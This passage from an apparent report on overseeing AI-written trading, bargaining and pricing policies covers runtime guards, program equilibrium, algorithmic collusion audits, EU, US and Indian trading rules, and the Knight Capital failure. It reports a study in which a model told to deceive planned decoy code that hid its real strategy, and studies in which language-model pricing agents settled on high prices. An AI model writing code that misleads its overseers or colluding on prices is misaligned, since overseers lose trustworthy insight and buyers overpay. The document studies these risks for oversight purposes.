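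The trading firm has the same difficulty. If the guard stops the rule when the firm holds 3,000 shares, the shares can still lose value. A $2 fall would cost $6,000, and the specification allows a daily loss that large only with a probability of 0.01. Selling all the shares at once could push the price down. Somebody has to choose in advance whether to hold or sell them, because the guard will act faster than anyone can decide.

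#### Harm from blocking

Guards can also stop actions that would have helped. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that replacing a policy's actions can force it into safe but inefficient behaviour. In trading, a badly written limit can increase the danger. If the guard adds purchases and sales together regardless of direction, a firm that has reached its limit by buying 3,000 shares can't sell any of them. The guard should instead calculate the largest positive and negative positions that outstanding orders could produce, and allow orders that bring the firm back within its limits.

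### Policies that come to depend on the guard

When developers train a policy with a guard in place, unsafe proposals may have no consequences. Hamilton and colleagues trained simulated spacecraft to dock with a Simplex guard switched on. In one version of the task, the spacecraft succeeded 92% of the time with the guard and 34% without it. Gadipudi and colleagues found a more extreme case, in which three simulated robots trained behind a barrier guard collided in 98.3% of runs once the guard was removed. The guard had turned many unsafe proposals into the same safe action, so training did little to discourage them.

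These policies learned by trial and reward, but the same thing could happen when an author model searches for high-scoring code. If the guard cuts every oversized order to 500 shares, a draft that orders 5,000 gets the same score as one that orders 500. The score then gives the search no basis for choosing the safer draft, and the guard becomes the only protection.

In *FAITH* (2026), policies that had not trained with the guard's corrections performed worse when the guard was on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to train a policy with the same guard it will run with, so that the policy learns to avoid being overruled.

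A reasonable compromise is to develop the policy with the guard but subtract points whenever the guard intervenes. In the docking task above, this narrowed the gap between the success rates with the guard (73%) and without it (46%). In a three-dimensional version, the policy succeeded 89% of the time with the guard and 92% without it, so it no longer depended on the guard. Because the results vary this much, the overseer should also test the finished policy in simulation with the guard switched off.

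Gadipudi and colleagues went further and trained a policy to work without the guard. They generated states in which robots were about to collide and taught the policy to copy the guard's corrections. When each robot sensed only its surroundings, the policies had no collisions in 1,800 runs under the training conditions. A policy trained with three robots also had no collisions with eight, but with twenty its collision rate reached 3.3% in random layouts. Removing a guard therefore makes most sense when it takes a lot of computation to run and the conditions are unlikely to change. A limit on trading orders takes almost no computation to check, so the firm should keep it.

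ESMA expects firms to record how often each control triggers. If a control that used to block two orders a month starts blocking two a day, either the policy or the market has changed, and someone should find out which before a case arises that the control doesn't cover.

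## Policies that bargain or set prices against other policies

A limit on a policy's individual actions does not constrain the other party to a trade, who also affects the result. The invented trading rule orders 600 shares at any price when the signal is 0.6 and the firm holds none. A rival who has read the code and can see the same signal could buy 600 shares first and resell them to the rule for 10 cents more each. The firm would pay $60 extra on an order that follows the approved formula exactly.

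### A bargaining script that the seller can read

Suppose that a firm uses an authored policy to bargain for machine parts. In round t, the script offers

start + (limit − start) × (t / T)^(1/β)

where T is the number of rounds and β controls how early the offers rise. With a start of $800, a limit of $1,000 and ten rounds, the offers are:

| Round | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $808 | $840 | $889 |
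| 5 | $850 | $900 | $941 |
| 8 | $928 | $960 | $979 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An overseer can prove that, whatever the seller does, the offer never exceeds $1,000 and never falls from one round to the next. But these properties don't determine the price the firm pays. A seller willing to accept $850 might do so in round 5, but if that seller has read the code, they can wait until round 10 and get $1,000, whatever the value of β. The firm may therefore have to hide the code from counterparties, even though the overseer can read it.

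Secrecy offers limited protection because a seller can work out the formula from the offers. Suppose the seller knows there are 10 rounds after the opening offer and guesses the general form of the curve. With β = 0.5, the script opens at $800, then offers $802 and $808. The increase over the opening offer is four times as large in round 2 as in round 1, so the exponent is 2 and the limit is 800 + 2 × 10², or $1,000. The overseer can test the script against a seller that does this calculation. The limit is too high if the firm would regret paying $1,000.

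### Letting fixed code set the price

*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) applies the same formula to freight brokers, who buy transport from trucking companies. In its system, fixed code sets every price, and a language model at most puts the numbers into words. The code calculates β by dividing 3 by the percentage gap between the broker's lowest price and its target. The broker gives way early to secure the truck when the gap is 2% (β = 1.5) and holds out when it is 15% (β = 0.2).

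Fuel prices and other news can change the target during a negotiation. Suppose the machine-parts script with β = 1 has offered $900 in round 5 when its limit drops to $940. The formula now gives 800 + 140 × 0.6 = $884 for round 6, which withdraws part of the last offer. Trucking companies take this as bad faith. The freight system instead uses the first whole-numbered point on the new curve that at least matches the last offer. Here that is point 8, or $912, and the offers continue from there. If the last offer is above the new target, the system repeats it. Nguyen and colleagues proved that this method never lowers an offer, and they found no withdrawn offers when they used it in simulated negotiations.

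They ran 115,125 such negotiations. In some, GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weight model, chose the broker's prices itself. The model withdrew part of an offer an average of 2.64 times per negotiation, which its instructions didn't forbid. It reached agreement in 69.6% of cases and the formula in 64.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The formula saved more money when it reached agreement. But against carriers that barely moved from their opening price, the model reached agreement in 33% of cases and the formula in only 4%.

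All the carriers had assigned bargaining styles, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a carrier works out the formula. The closest case is a scripted carrier that conceded almost nothing until after round 7. The broker kept 67% of its price range against this carrier, compared with 81% against a cooperative one.

The formula receives only numbers, so a carrier's arguments can't raise its offer. A model that reads the carrier's messages could still pass on the wrong number or reveal the limit in a reply. The tests in which models played the carriers used template messages from the broker, so they don't measure that risk.

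Leaving the terms to a live model carries a larger risk. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested nine models by having them bargain with each other over supply contracts. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. An automatic profit check would block such contracts, and in the machine-parts script that check is a comparison with the limit. Even capable models did better or worse depending on their opponent. When two providers' models swapped buyer and seller roles, the division of the gains shifted by 7 to 18 percentage points.

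### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied what happens when each program can read the other's source code before it acts. Their usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, here with one round and these payoffs:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 each | 0 for you, 5 for the opponent |
| You defect | 5 for you, 0 for the opponent | 1 each |

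Two players who simply choose an action both defect and get 1, since defecting always pays more. Programs that can read each other allow a better outcome. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither owner could earn more by submitting a different program while the other stayed the same. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea in 2004, along with a program now known as CliqueBot:

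```python
def clique_bot(my_code, opponent_code):
    if opponent_code == my_code:
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate and earn 3 each. An owner who switches to any other program faces defection and earns at most 1, so the two copies are in equilibrium. But CliqueBot is fragile, because both programs defect if one owner renames a variable.

DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", can cooperate with an opponent whose code differs from its own. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise, so no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates.

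Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the limit on proof length is large enough, even though each has to prove something that depends on what the other can prove. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic, for proofs of limited length. Roughly, Löb's theorem is that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both copies cooperate. If it had a short enough proof, both copies would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By the limited-length version of the theorem, such a proof exists.

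An overseer can establish from DupocBot's code alone that nobody can exploit it, but not whether it will cooperate, because that depends on the opponent. CupodBot, a similar-looking program that cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent will defect, can do much worse. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled the open problem of what happens when the two meet. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot turns it into CupodBot, so by symmetry the two must choose opposite actions. Since nobody can exploit DupocBot, it must be the one that defects, so it earns 5 and CupodBot earns nothing.

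### What models write when the opponent can read it

Besides testing how well models predict programs, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had a model write programs for both sides of repeated games. The model was Kimi-K2, a Chinese open-weight model that newer ones have since overtaken. They gave it one of three goals: to maximise its score, to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or to do so using deception wherever that helped.

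The researchers did ten runs of ten rounds each. In every round, both players wrote a new program after seeing the opponent's previous program and the results so far. The two programs then played ten moves of the prisoner's dilemma, with access to each other's current code. The researchers also used a game in which players collect coins on a grid.

The deceptive players, which wrote misleading code, didn't substantially outscore their opponents in either game, and the cooperative players lost only moderate amounts to them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. After the first round, they also made much less use of the opponent's code while playing. The players could instead adapt between rounds to what the opponent had done.

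Code written to mislead an opponent can also mislead the overseer. In the coin game, one deceptive player planned to use a function called `naive_greedy_move` as a decoy, while another function made the real choice by simulating the opponent's next move. It also planned to leave any mention of simulation out of the code. The model explained all of this in a written strategy that the opponent never saw. An overseer who asked for that document would have discovered the trick, but only because the model had been instructed to describe any deception there.

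### How much the programs need to know

Companies rarely see a competitor's complete code. To study partial information, Duclaux and colleagues took eight programs for the prisoner's dilemma and gave each one only probabilities for which opponent it faced. They measured transparency on a scale from 0, where the probabilities reveal nothing about the opponent, to 1, where they identify it. A program cooperated if the probability was high enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with under full information.

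Duclaux and colleagues found that cooperation appears suddenly as transparency rises. When programs required 80% confidence and the information reflected how opponents behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 involved mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population of competing programs reached it. Programs that required more confidence needed more transparency, and those that required certainty needed to identify the opponent exactly.

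The researchers checked the underlying theory in about 159,000 lines of Lean code, written mostly by Claude models. A few outcomes depend on an unsolved question about the length of certain proofs. If the main analysis assumes the wrong answer, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but not through a single threshold.

They also proved that information about the programs does not prevent mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma if each owner can change what a program does without changing what the opponent sees. Test results can have this weakness, because a program can pass every test and behave differently on other inputs.

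Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation between programs as a danger, because AI agents that are supposed to check one another could collude instead. Sellers' pricing programs could similarly collude against buyers. Keeping the pricing code secret removes one way for these programs to coordinate, but they usually still have access to each other's prices.

### Two price-matching rules

In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) studied a market with two sellers and no production costs. Prices are whole numbers from 2 to 10, and one buyer per period buys from the cheaper seller, or from a random seller if the prices are equal. Each seller must choose a complete pricing rule before the first period, and the sellers then take turns changing their prices over 50 periods.

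Suppose that both sellers use a rule that starts at 10 and then matches the other's price. Each rule looks harmless on its own, even good for buyers, because it follows every price cut. Together they keep the price at 10, and each seller earns an average of 5 per period. A seller who cuts the price to 9 earns 9 once, but the other then matches it and both earn 4.5 from then on. The seller who cut the price gains 4 immediately but loses 0.5 in every later period, so the gain is gone after eight more periods.

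If the other seller instead undercuts by 1 at every turn, the same matching rule follows the price down to 2, so nobody can tell from the rule alone whether buyers will pay 10 or 2.

The market is small enough that Hillenbrand and colleagues could compare all pairs of 67,068 possible rules, about 4.5 billion combinations. They found that every price from 2 to 10 can be stable. A runtime guard that limits prices to this range would allow all of them.

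### Pricing rules written by models

Hillenbrand and colleagues also had language models choose the rules, and told them to maximise their own profit. Each model played five games and could revise its rule after each one. Most models settled on matching rules with high starting prices. Llama 3.3, an older model, produced lower prices than human participants. GLM-5 with extended reasoning produced higher prices than any other group, human or AI.

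When the researchers paired different models as well as identical ones, prices averaged 3.55, about the same as for people working without advice. In the pairs where both models used extended reasoning, the average was 5.20, even though nobody told them to cooperate with a competitor. There were only 15 such pairs, and the models picked rules from a menu instead of writing free-form code.

In Ershov and Lyons's *Managing Algorithm Development among Third Party Contractors* (2025), hired programmers and a language model wrote pricing algorithms. On average, these were less sophisticated than the learning algorithms that economists usually study. Wrong assumptions about demand posed the biggest risk of excessive prices. For example, a program that underestimates how many customers will leave after a price rise may charge too much even without coordinating with a competitor. An overseer can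 check a single program for this fault by comparing its assumptions with sales data.

More of the evidence concerns models that set prices live. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that such models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions made a substantial difference. Someone overseeing a pricing rule written by a model therefore has reason to read that model's instructions as well as the rule. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, also considers it possible that AI systems told to maximise profit will learn to coordinate without anyone intending it (*AI and collusion frontiers opportunities and challenges*, 2026).

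Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and tried three remedies. Instructions that warned against collusion reduced high prices but didn't eliminate them. Subtracting expected legal damages from profits brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a new competitor lowered them most. A developer could also subtract expected damages when scoring drafts of a pricing rule to choose among them, though Garra tested this only on live models.

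### Auditing the code

American courts generally require evidence of an agreement between competitors, not just high prices, to find illegal price-fixing. One reason is that nobody can see the strategy in a manager's head. In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington pointed out that a pricing program's strategy can be inspected, and proposed prohibiting programs with certain properties, mainly those that reward a competitor's high prices and punish low ones. A regulator could look for this behavior in the source code, or feed the program simulated prices and see how it responds.

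Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, object that reading code requires expensive experts, can expose trade secrets and reveals little about a large neural network. Tests with simulated prices can cover only a tiny share of the situations a complex program might meet. A program could also behave well only when tested, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

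These objections are weaker for a short authored rule. An expert can read the matching rule in a minute, and a computer can test it at every price. Deciding what to prohibit is harder. If the regulator changes the rival's price in the rule's input from 10 to 9, the rule lowers its own price to 9. That could be a punishment for undercutting, but ordinary competitors also match lower prices.

The US Department of Justice alleged that a feature of RealPage's pricing software applied price increases in full but softened decreases by using an average of past prices. A proposed settlement from November 2025 would require the feature to treat increases and decreases alike. Hillenbrand and colleagues argue that this standard may be too narrow, because price matching also treats them alike and can still keep prices high.

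Prohibiting threats altogether might not work either. Aaron Roth and four colleagues found that prices can be high even when the algorithms are incapable of threats, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025). Roth concludes that "it's hard to figure out what to rule out".

### Auditing the behaviour

Hartline and colleagues propose to test a seller's records instead. For each price the seller charged, the auditor asks whether another price would have earned more in those same periods, with competitors' prices unchanged. The average missed profit is the calibrated regret:

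max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [u(σ(p)) − u(p)]

Here T is the number of periods, p is the price charged in each period, and u is the profit a price would have earned in that period. The function σ replaces each price with another, such as every 10 with a 9. A seller passes if the regret approaches zero as the data accumulates.

Two matching rules at a price of 10 clearly fail, because each seller earns 5 per period on average but could have earned 9 by charging 9 while the other charged 10, a regret of 4. Two sellers at a price of 2 earn 1 each and would earn nothing at a higher price, so their regret is zero.

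The test compares each price separately because a single average can hide collusion. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, a seller can recognise buyers who won't pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its competitor. No single price for all buyers would earn more, so the seller passes a simpler test. But charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66 would raise its profit, which the calibrated test detects. Hotels can also raise their prices on the same busy days without failing the test, since each is responding to real demand.

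The records need to show what other prices would have earned, which a seller doesn't normally know. The program therefore has to try other prices occasionally and log the probability of each choice. If it tries a price 5% of the time, the auditor counts each result at that price twenty times. A firm with a deterministic pricing rule would have to add randomness to it. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) relaxes the original requirement that every price have some chance of being chosen.

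Unknown costs are a more serious weakness. If producing each unit costs c, the regret of the matching rules at a price of 10 is

(9 − c) − (10 − c) / 2 = 4 − c/2

which reaches zero when c is 8. The auditor has to assume the most favourable plausible cost, so a seller with no costs passes if the auditor can't rule out a cost of 8. Experiments in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* confirmed that a regulator who knows very little about costs may miss excessive prices.

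Firms may also dispute the test itself. A seller charging 10 can argue that cutting its price to 9 would be a mistake because the competitor would match it. The test deliberately ignores that reaction. Hartline and colleagues regard high prices that depend on that reaction as collusion, but American law doesn't prohibit them without an agreement. A badly designed program can also fail the test, which can't distinguish collusion from incompetence.

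| | Code audit | Data audit |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The program's text and its responses to simulated prices | Logged prices, their probabilities and the resulting sales |
| Timing | Before release | After enough sales, when buyers may already have overpaid |
| Two matching rules at 10 | Pass, unless the law forbids price matching | Fail, if the auditor knows that costs are low |
| Main difficulty | Deciding which features to forbid | Estimating costs and the profit from other prices |

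An overseer can combine the two by calculating the regret in a simulator before release. The simulator can calculate what every price would have earned, and the firm knows its own costs. The result depends on the choice of opponents, because the matching rule looks competitive against an undercutting rule and collusive against a copy of itself.

A tournament can also show which rules firms would want to keep using. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) compared six pricing strategies based on language models and found that two were stable choices and earned profits close to those of full collusion. A tournament covers only the opponents included in it, and a real competitor can replace its program the day after the overseer approves the firm's.

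## Releasing, changing and stopping a policy

An overseer approves one version of a policy for one set of conditions, but the policy or the conditions can change soon afterwards. Financial regulators have dealt with this problem for more than a decade, because firms ran trading algorithms unattended long before language models could write them. Their rules cover an algorithm from its first release to its shutdown, and most of these rules would suit an AI-written policy in any field.

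### The procedure for trading firms

The most detailed rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, usually called RTS 6, which also contains the order limits and the five-second deadline for alerts described earlier. It still applies in the EU, and Britain kept its own version after leaving. The FCA also expects firms to keep an inventory of their algorithms.

| Step | What the firm does | For the invented trading rule |
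|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Lists each algorithm with its purpose, owner, operators and markets | Follows a signal in one stock on one exchange, and belongs to a named trader |
| Approval | Has a person chosen by senior management authorise the release | The risk manager signs for one exact version of the code |
| Limited release | Sets limits on the instruments, orders, positions and trading venues | The position may not go beyond 20 shares in the first week |
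| Monitoring | Watches trading as it happens and responds to alerts | An alert goes to the owner and the risk manager when the guard blocks an order |
| Material change | Reviews, tests and authorises the new version, and records the change | A new formula, data feed or stock sends the rule back to the risk manager |
| Shutdown | Can cancel all unexecuted orders immediately | The guard also refuses any new order from the rule |
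| Yearly review | Reassesses the algorithms, the controls and the approval process | The owner checks how late position reports were during the year |

The limited release keeps the loss from a fault small. Suppose the firm shrinks the rule's target to 20 × s shares and the guard counts every order as soon as the rule sends it. If the signal s is 1 and reports are late, the rule buys 20 shares and orders 20 more a second later. The guard blocks the second order, so the firm discovers the fault while it holds only 20 shares. Firms in the FCA's review made small pilot trades for this purpose and examined them closely. But trades this small don't move the price, and if reports are late only on busy days, a trial in a quiet week won't reveal the fault.

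To stop the trading rule, the firm has to block new orders as well as cancel existing ones. Cancelling orders, which RTS 6 calls "kill functionality", is not enough because the rule's orders fill at once, leaving nothing to cancel, and it sends another a second later. The firm must also know which algorithm sent each order, or it can't stop one algorithm without stopping them all. RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have access to the kill function or to be in constant contact with someone who does.

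For the yearly review, the firm's risk managers write a report, internal auditors check it and senior managers approve it. The firm also tests whether its systems can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months. That test is of little use for a rule that sends one order a second, and it is more useful to check whether the assumptions behind the rule's tests and proofs still hold.

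### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

In 2012 Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes how one faulty software release nearly ruined the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

The fault began years earlier in SMARS, the system that split customers' parent orders into child orders and sent them to exchanges. SMARS had a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares already traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program, so Power Peg would no longer stop when a parent order was complete. Knight didn't retest Power Peg after the change.

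In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to the eight servers in stages but missed one. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

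From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.

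Staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which caused Power Peg to start running on those too. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Knight lost more than $460 million and later paid a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC (2013).

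| Stage | What went wrong | Check that could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight left unused code on live servers | Deleting code when its use ends |
| 2005 | Knight moved the counting step without retesting Power Peg | Retesting every function that relied on that step |
| Writing the new code | The same flag had different meanings in the old and new code | Using a new flag that the old code would not recognise |
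| Copying the code | The technician missed one server | A second technician, or an automatic comparison of all eight servers |
| Before the market opened | Nobody acted on the 97 emails | An alert that someone must resolve before trading starts |
| First seconds of trading | SMARS sent orders for parent orders that were already complete | Comparing orders leaving SMARS with those that entered it |
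| The next 45 minutes | Staff changed live code while trading continued | A written instruction to disconnect the system before investigating |

The SEC's order directly supports most of these checks, but the new flag is inferred from the order's description of events. An automatic limit on the firm's total position would also have contained the damage. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected many of the unwanted trades, but had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second. Knight's monitoring screen didn't show the limits, fell behind during heavy trading and relied on someone watching it.

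Knight had reviewed its controls the year before, but its compliance staff mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 the firm had also lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live prices. It fixed that problem but didn't look for other ways that faulty orders could reach the market.

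Knight's eighth server ran a different program from the one the firm meant to release. An overseer can guard against this with a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anything in the file changes. The approval record contains the hash of the approved policy, and each machine runs a file only if its hash matches. This check would have caught the missed server, but it would not catch unused code inside the approved file, so the reviewer still has to ask which branches never run and have them removed.

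### What the FCA found in ten firms

The kind of controls Knight lacked seem to have become normal. All ten firms in the FCA's 2025 review had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, and many ran these controls on an internal server, so an order that breached them could not leave the firm. Most firms also had complete inventories of their algorithms, though some of these did not list the people allowed to operate each one.

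Testing was less consistent. Besides the narrow simulations and reliance on sellers' tests mentioned earlier, the FCA found that some firms had no written testing procedures and some had a poor grasp of how a vendor had developed the algorithm they used.

Compliance staff at some firms questioned developers closely about how an algorithm would behave, while those at other firms knew too little about the technology to challenge it. RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of the firm's algorithms. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) concludes from this that the algorithms should be explainable, which favours short programs over large networks.

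The FCA reviewed only ten firms and rarely counted how many had each weakness, so its findings don't show how common the problems are. They are still a useful warning, because a firm with an author model is in much the same position as one that buys its algorithms. In both cases, the firm didn't write the code, which may have come with its own tests. Under RTS 6, the firm remains fully responsible and must know enough about the software to meet its obligations, so it should run its own tests on its own simulator.

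ESMA also expects a firm to be able to suspend an outsourced algorithm without the supplier's consent. An authored policy meets this condition easily if it runs on the firm's own machines, because the firm doesn't need the author model to run or stop it.

### Duties on the firm, the broker or the exchange

RTS 6 places most obligations on the trading firm. The American market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which brokers have had to follow since 2011, focuses on the point where orders enter the market. India's rules for retail investors also require algorithms to be registered with the exchange.

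| | EU and UK | United States | India, for retail investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | The trading firm | The broker with access to the market | The broker, under the exchange's supervision |
| Before release | The firm tests and authorises each algorithm | The broker sets up controls on all orders | The exchange gives permission for each algorithm, with an exception for some that investors write themselves |
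| After a change | The firm tests and authorises substantial updates | The broker keeps its controls effective and reviews them at least yearly | The broker asks the exchange to approve any change |
| Stopping | The firm cancels its orders | The broker's controls block orders above preset limits | The exchange can also block all orders from one algorithm |

Under the American rule, a broker must block orders that would exceed a total credit or capital limit, as well as orders that look mistaken or duplicated. The broker's chief executive must certify these controls every year. The controls apply whoever wrote the algorithm, and a faulty policy can't switch them off. But a broker may not know what a customer's policy is supposed to do. When reports arrive late, the trading rule accumulates 10,000 shares instead of 1,000. At $50 a share they are worth $500,000, so a broker that sets the customer's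 limit at $1 million would not block the orders.

The contrast between Europe and America is only partial. According to ESMA, European firms that give clients direct access to an exchange must apply their own controls to the clients' orders. In America, the SEC faulted Knight for how it released code as well as for the resulting orders.

SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025) sets out India's framework for algorithmic trading by retail investors. SEBI, the country's securities regulator, postponed the framework's start twice, and it applies to all brokers from 1 April 2026 (SEBI, 2025). Every order from an algorithm carries a tag from the exchange, so investigators can trace the order and the exchange can shut off the algorithm that sent it.

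SEBI calls an algorithm a "white box" if its logic is disclosed and users can replicate it, and a "black box" if they can't. A black-box provider must register as a research analyst, keep a detailed report on each algorithm, and register an algorithm again as a new one whenever its logic changes. A four-line trading rule would be a black box if the provider kept it secret. A small network might count as a black box even if the provider published every weight, because SEBI's definition of a white box requires logic that users can understand.

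In India, investors with programming skills can run algorithms they have developed themselves without registering them, up to a threshold of ten orders a second (Tiwari, 2025, *NSE issues compliance standards to regulate algo trading from August*). Slower algorithms still need a standard tag, according to the National Stock Exchange's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025). The trading rule sends one order a second, even when it is buying ten times too many shares, so this threshold would not bring it to the exchange's attention. It is also unclear whether an investor who asks a model for a rule has "developed" it.

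The exchange does forbid algorithms from placing market orders, which accept any available price, so the trading rule would need a price limit before anyone could use it there. The Indian rules are still developing. Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reported in November that the exchange had tightened its requirements for the fixed internet addresses that these investors use. SEBI is also finalising AI guidelines that include kill switches and human oversight, according to IANS's *SEBI plans graded broker compliance, AI sandbox and corporate bond market reforms* (2026).

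### When the author model rewrites the rule every night

All three regimes depend on somebody being able to keep up with the changes. An author model could analyze each day's trading and submit a new version of the rule that night, or about 250 versions a year.

ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance with the rules. Its examples include changes to the algorithm's markets, risk limits and data feeds, and to how it sets price, timing or quantity. By this definition, nearly every nightly rewrite is material. ESMA also warns that a series of small changes can add up to a material one that nobody has tested.

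One version of the trading rule orders nothing when the last confirmed position update is too old. The age limit starts at two seconds, and the firm treats any change of up to 5% as minor. In the simulator, short delays are common and long ones never happen, so a higher limit always allows a few more profitable orders. The author model raises the limit by 5% every night.

On the nineteenth night the time limit passes five seconds, although no single change has reached a quarter of a second. Suppose the records then stop updating at 250 shares while the signal stays at 0.4. With the original time limit, the rule would buy 150 shares three times and stop at 700. The new version buys six times and reaches 1,150, which breaks the firm's position limit.

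The remedy is to compare each version with the last fully tested one instead of the previous night's. With a 5% allowance, the rule would then go back for testing on the second night. For a rule this small, a computer can also run both versions on every combination of inputs and list the decisions that differ. Ages from 0 to 60 seconds give about 244 million combinations, which is still manageable.

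The FCA found that some firms require a senior manager to approve every change, and that some check whether staff have misclassified material changes as minor. A senior manager who had to approve a new version every night might soon stop reading closely, as experienced reviewers of AI-written code seem to do.

A change outside the code can matter as much as a change to it. If the firm moves the same rule to another stock, or the data supplier changes how it calculates the signal, the file and its hash stay the same, but the old test results may no longer apply. An update to the author model can affect every later version of the policy, though not the one already running.

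#### What to record

RTS 6 requires a record of when someone made each material change, who made it, who approved it and what it was. When a model writes the change, the entry for who made it should name the person responsible for running the model. The firm also needs to keep more than the four required items:

| Record | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|
| The exact code and its hash | The same prompt may produce different code next time |
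| The author model's version and settings | The supplier may update or withdraw the model |
| The prompt, data and feedback | A small change in wording can alter the rule |
| The number of drafts and their scores | The best of many backtests may owe its score to luck |
| The tests and proofs, with the simulator's version | They show what the approver knew at the time |
| The differences from the last fully tested version | They reveal gradual drift |
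| The approver and the time of approval | They identify who answers for the decision |

With these records, an investigator can identify which other versions share a fault. If the firm discovers that the simulator has ignored late reports since March, it can list every policy it has tested there since then and withdraw the ones still running.

### Approving the authoring process

A firm that can't review 250 versions a year might prefer to approve the process that produces them. There is a precedent in aviation. Engineers often draw an aircraft's control logic as a diagram, and a code generator translates it into a program. Normally they have to verify the generated code much as if a person had written it. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, they can skip some of this work if they first qualify the generator, which means showing that it can be trusted for that purpose.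 The more harm a software fault could cause, the stronger the evidence they need. The qualification applies to a particular version of the generator and a particular use.

An author model is poorly suited to this treatment. Correct output from a code generator is precisely defined, because the program must do what the diagram specifies, and people have already reviewed the diagram. But an author model itself decides what the policy should do. It may also write something different each time, and its supplier may replace it within months.

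A good track record also takes a long time to build. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the model's versions are faulty, the firm would need about 300 versions in a row without a fault. At one version a night, that takes about ten months, and the count starts again with a new model. The calculation also assumes that someone examined each version well enough to find any fault.

It makes more sense to qualify the checks that every version has to pass. The author model can then change freely, as long as it can't alter the checks. A process like this could reasonably replace approval of each version if:

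1. The specification covers the harms that matter and includes a progress property, so that a policy that does nothing fails.
2. Software tests or proves every requirement for each version, and someone regularly plants faults to confirm that the checks still catch them.
3. A runtime guard that the author model can't change limits the damage from anything the checks miss.
4. The system compares each version with the last one a person approved, and can return to that version automatically.
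5. A person has to approve any change to the specification, the simulator, the checks, the guard or the data feeds.

The firm can make the process easier to approve by narrowing what the author model may change. In the version of the trading rule that counts unreported orders, suppose the model may only choose the multiplier k, which is now 1,000, from the range 0 to 1,000. If every order fills at once and in full, the firm's position after each order is k × s. A constraint solver can treat k as an unknown and prove that

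0 ≤ k ≤ 1,000 and −1 ≤ s ≤ 1 imply −1,000 ≤ k × s ≤ 1,000

This single proof shows that every nightly choice of k stays within the position limit. The model could still pick a multiplier that loses money, so the firm would also need a limit on daily losses. Any request from the model to add a second signal would go to the risk manager.

This arrangement may still conflict with current rules. RTS 6 requires a designated person to authorise each substantial update, and ESMA's definition covers any modification that may alter behaviour. A firm could argue that a new value of k is only a setting of an already approved algorithm, but it should ask its regulator before relying on that argument. The argument is weaker under India's framework, because the broker must seek approval for any change to an approved algorithm.

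### Whether the rule is itself an "AI system"

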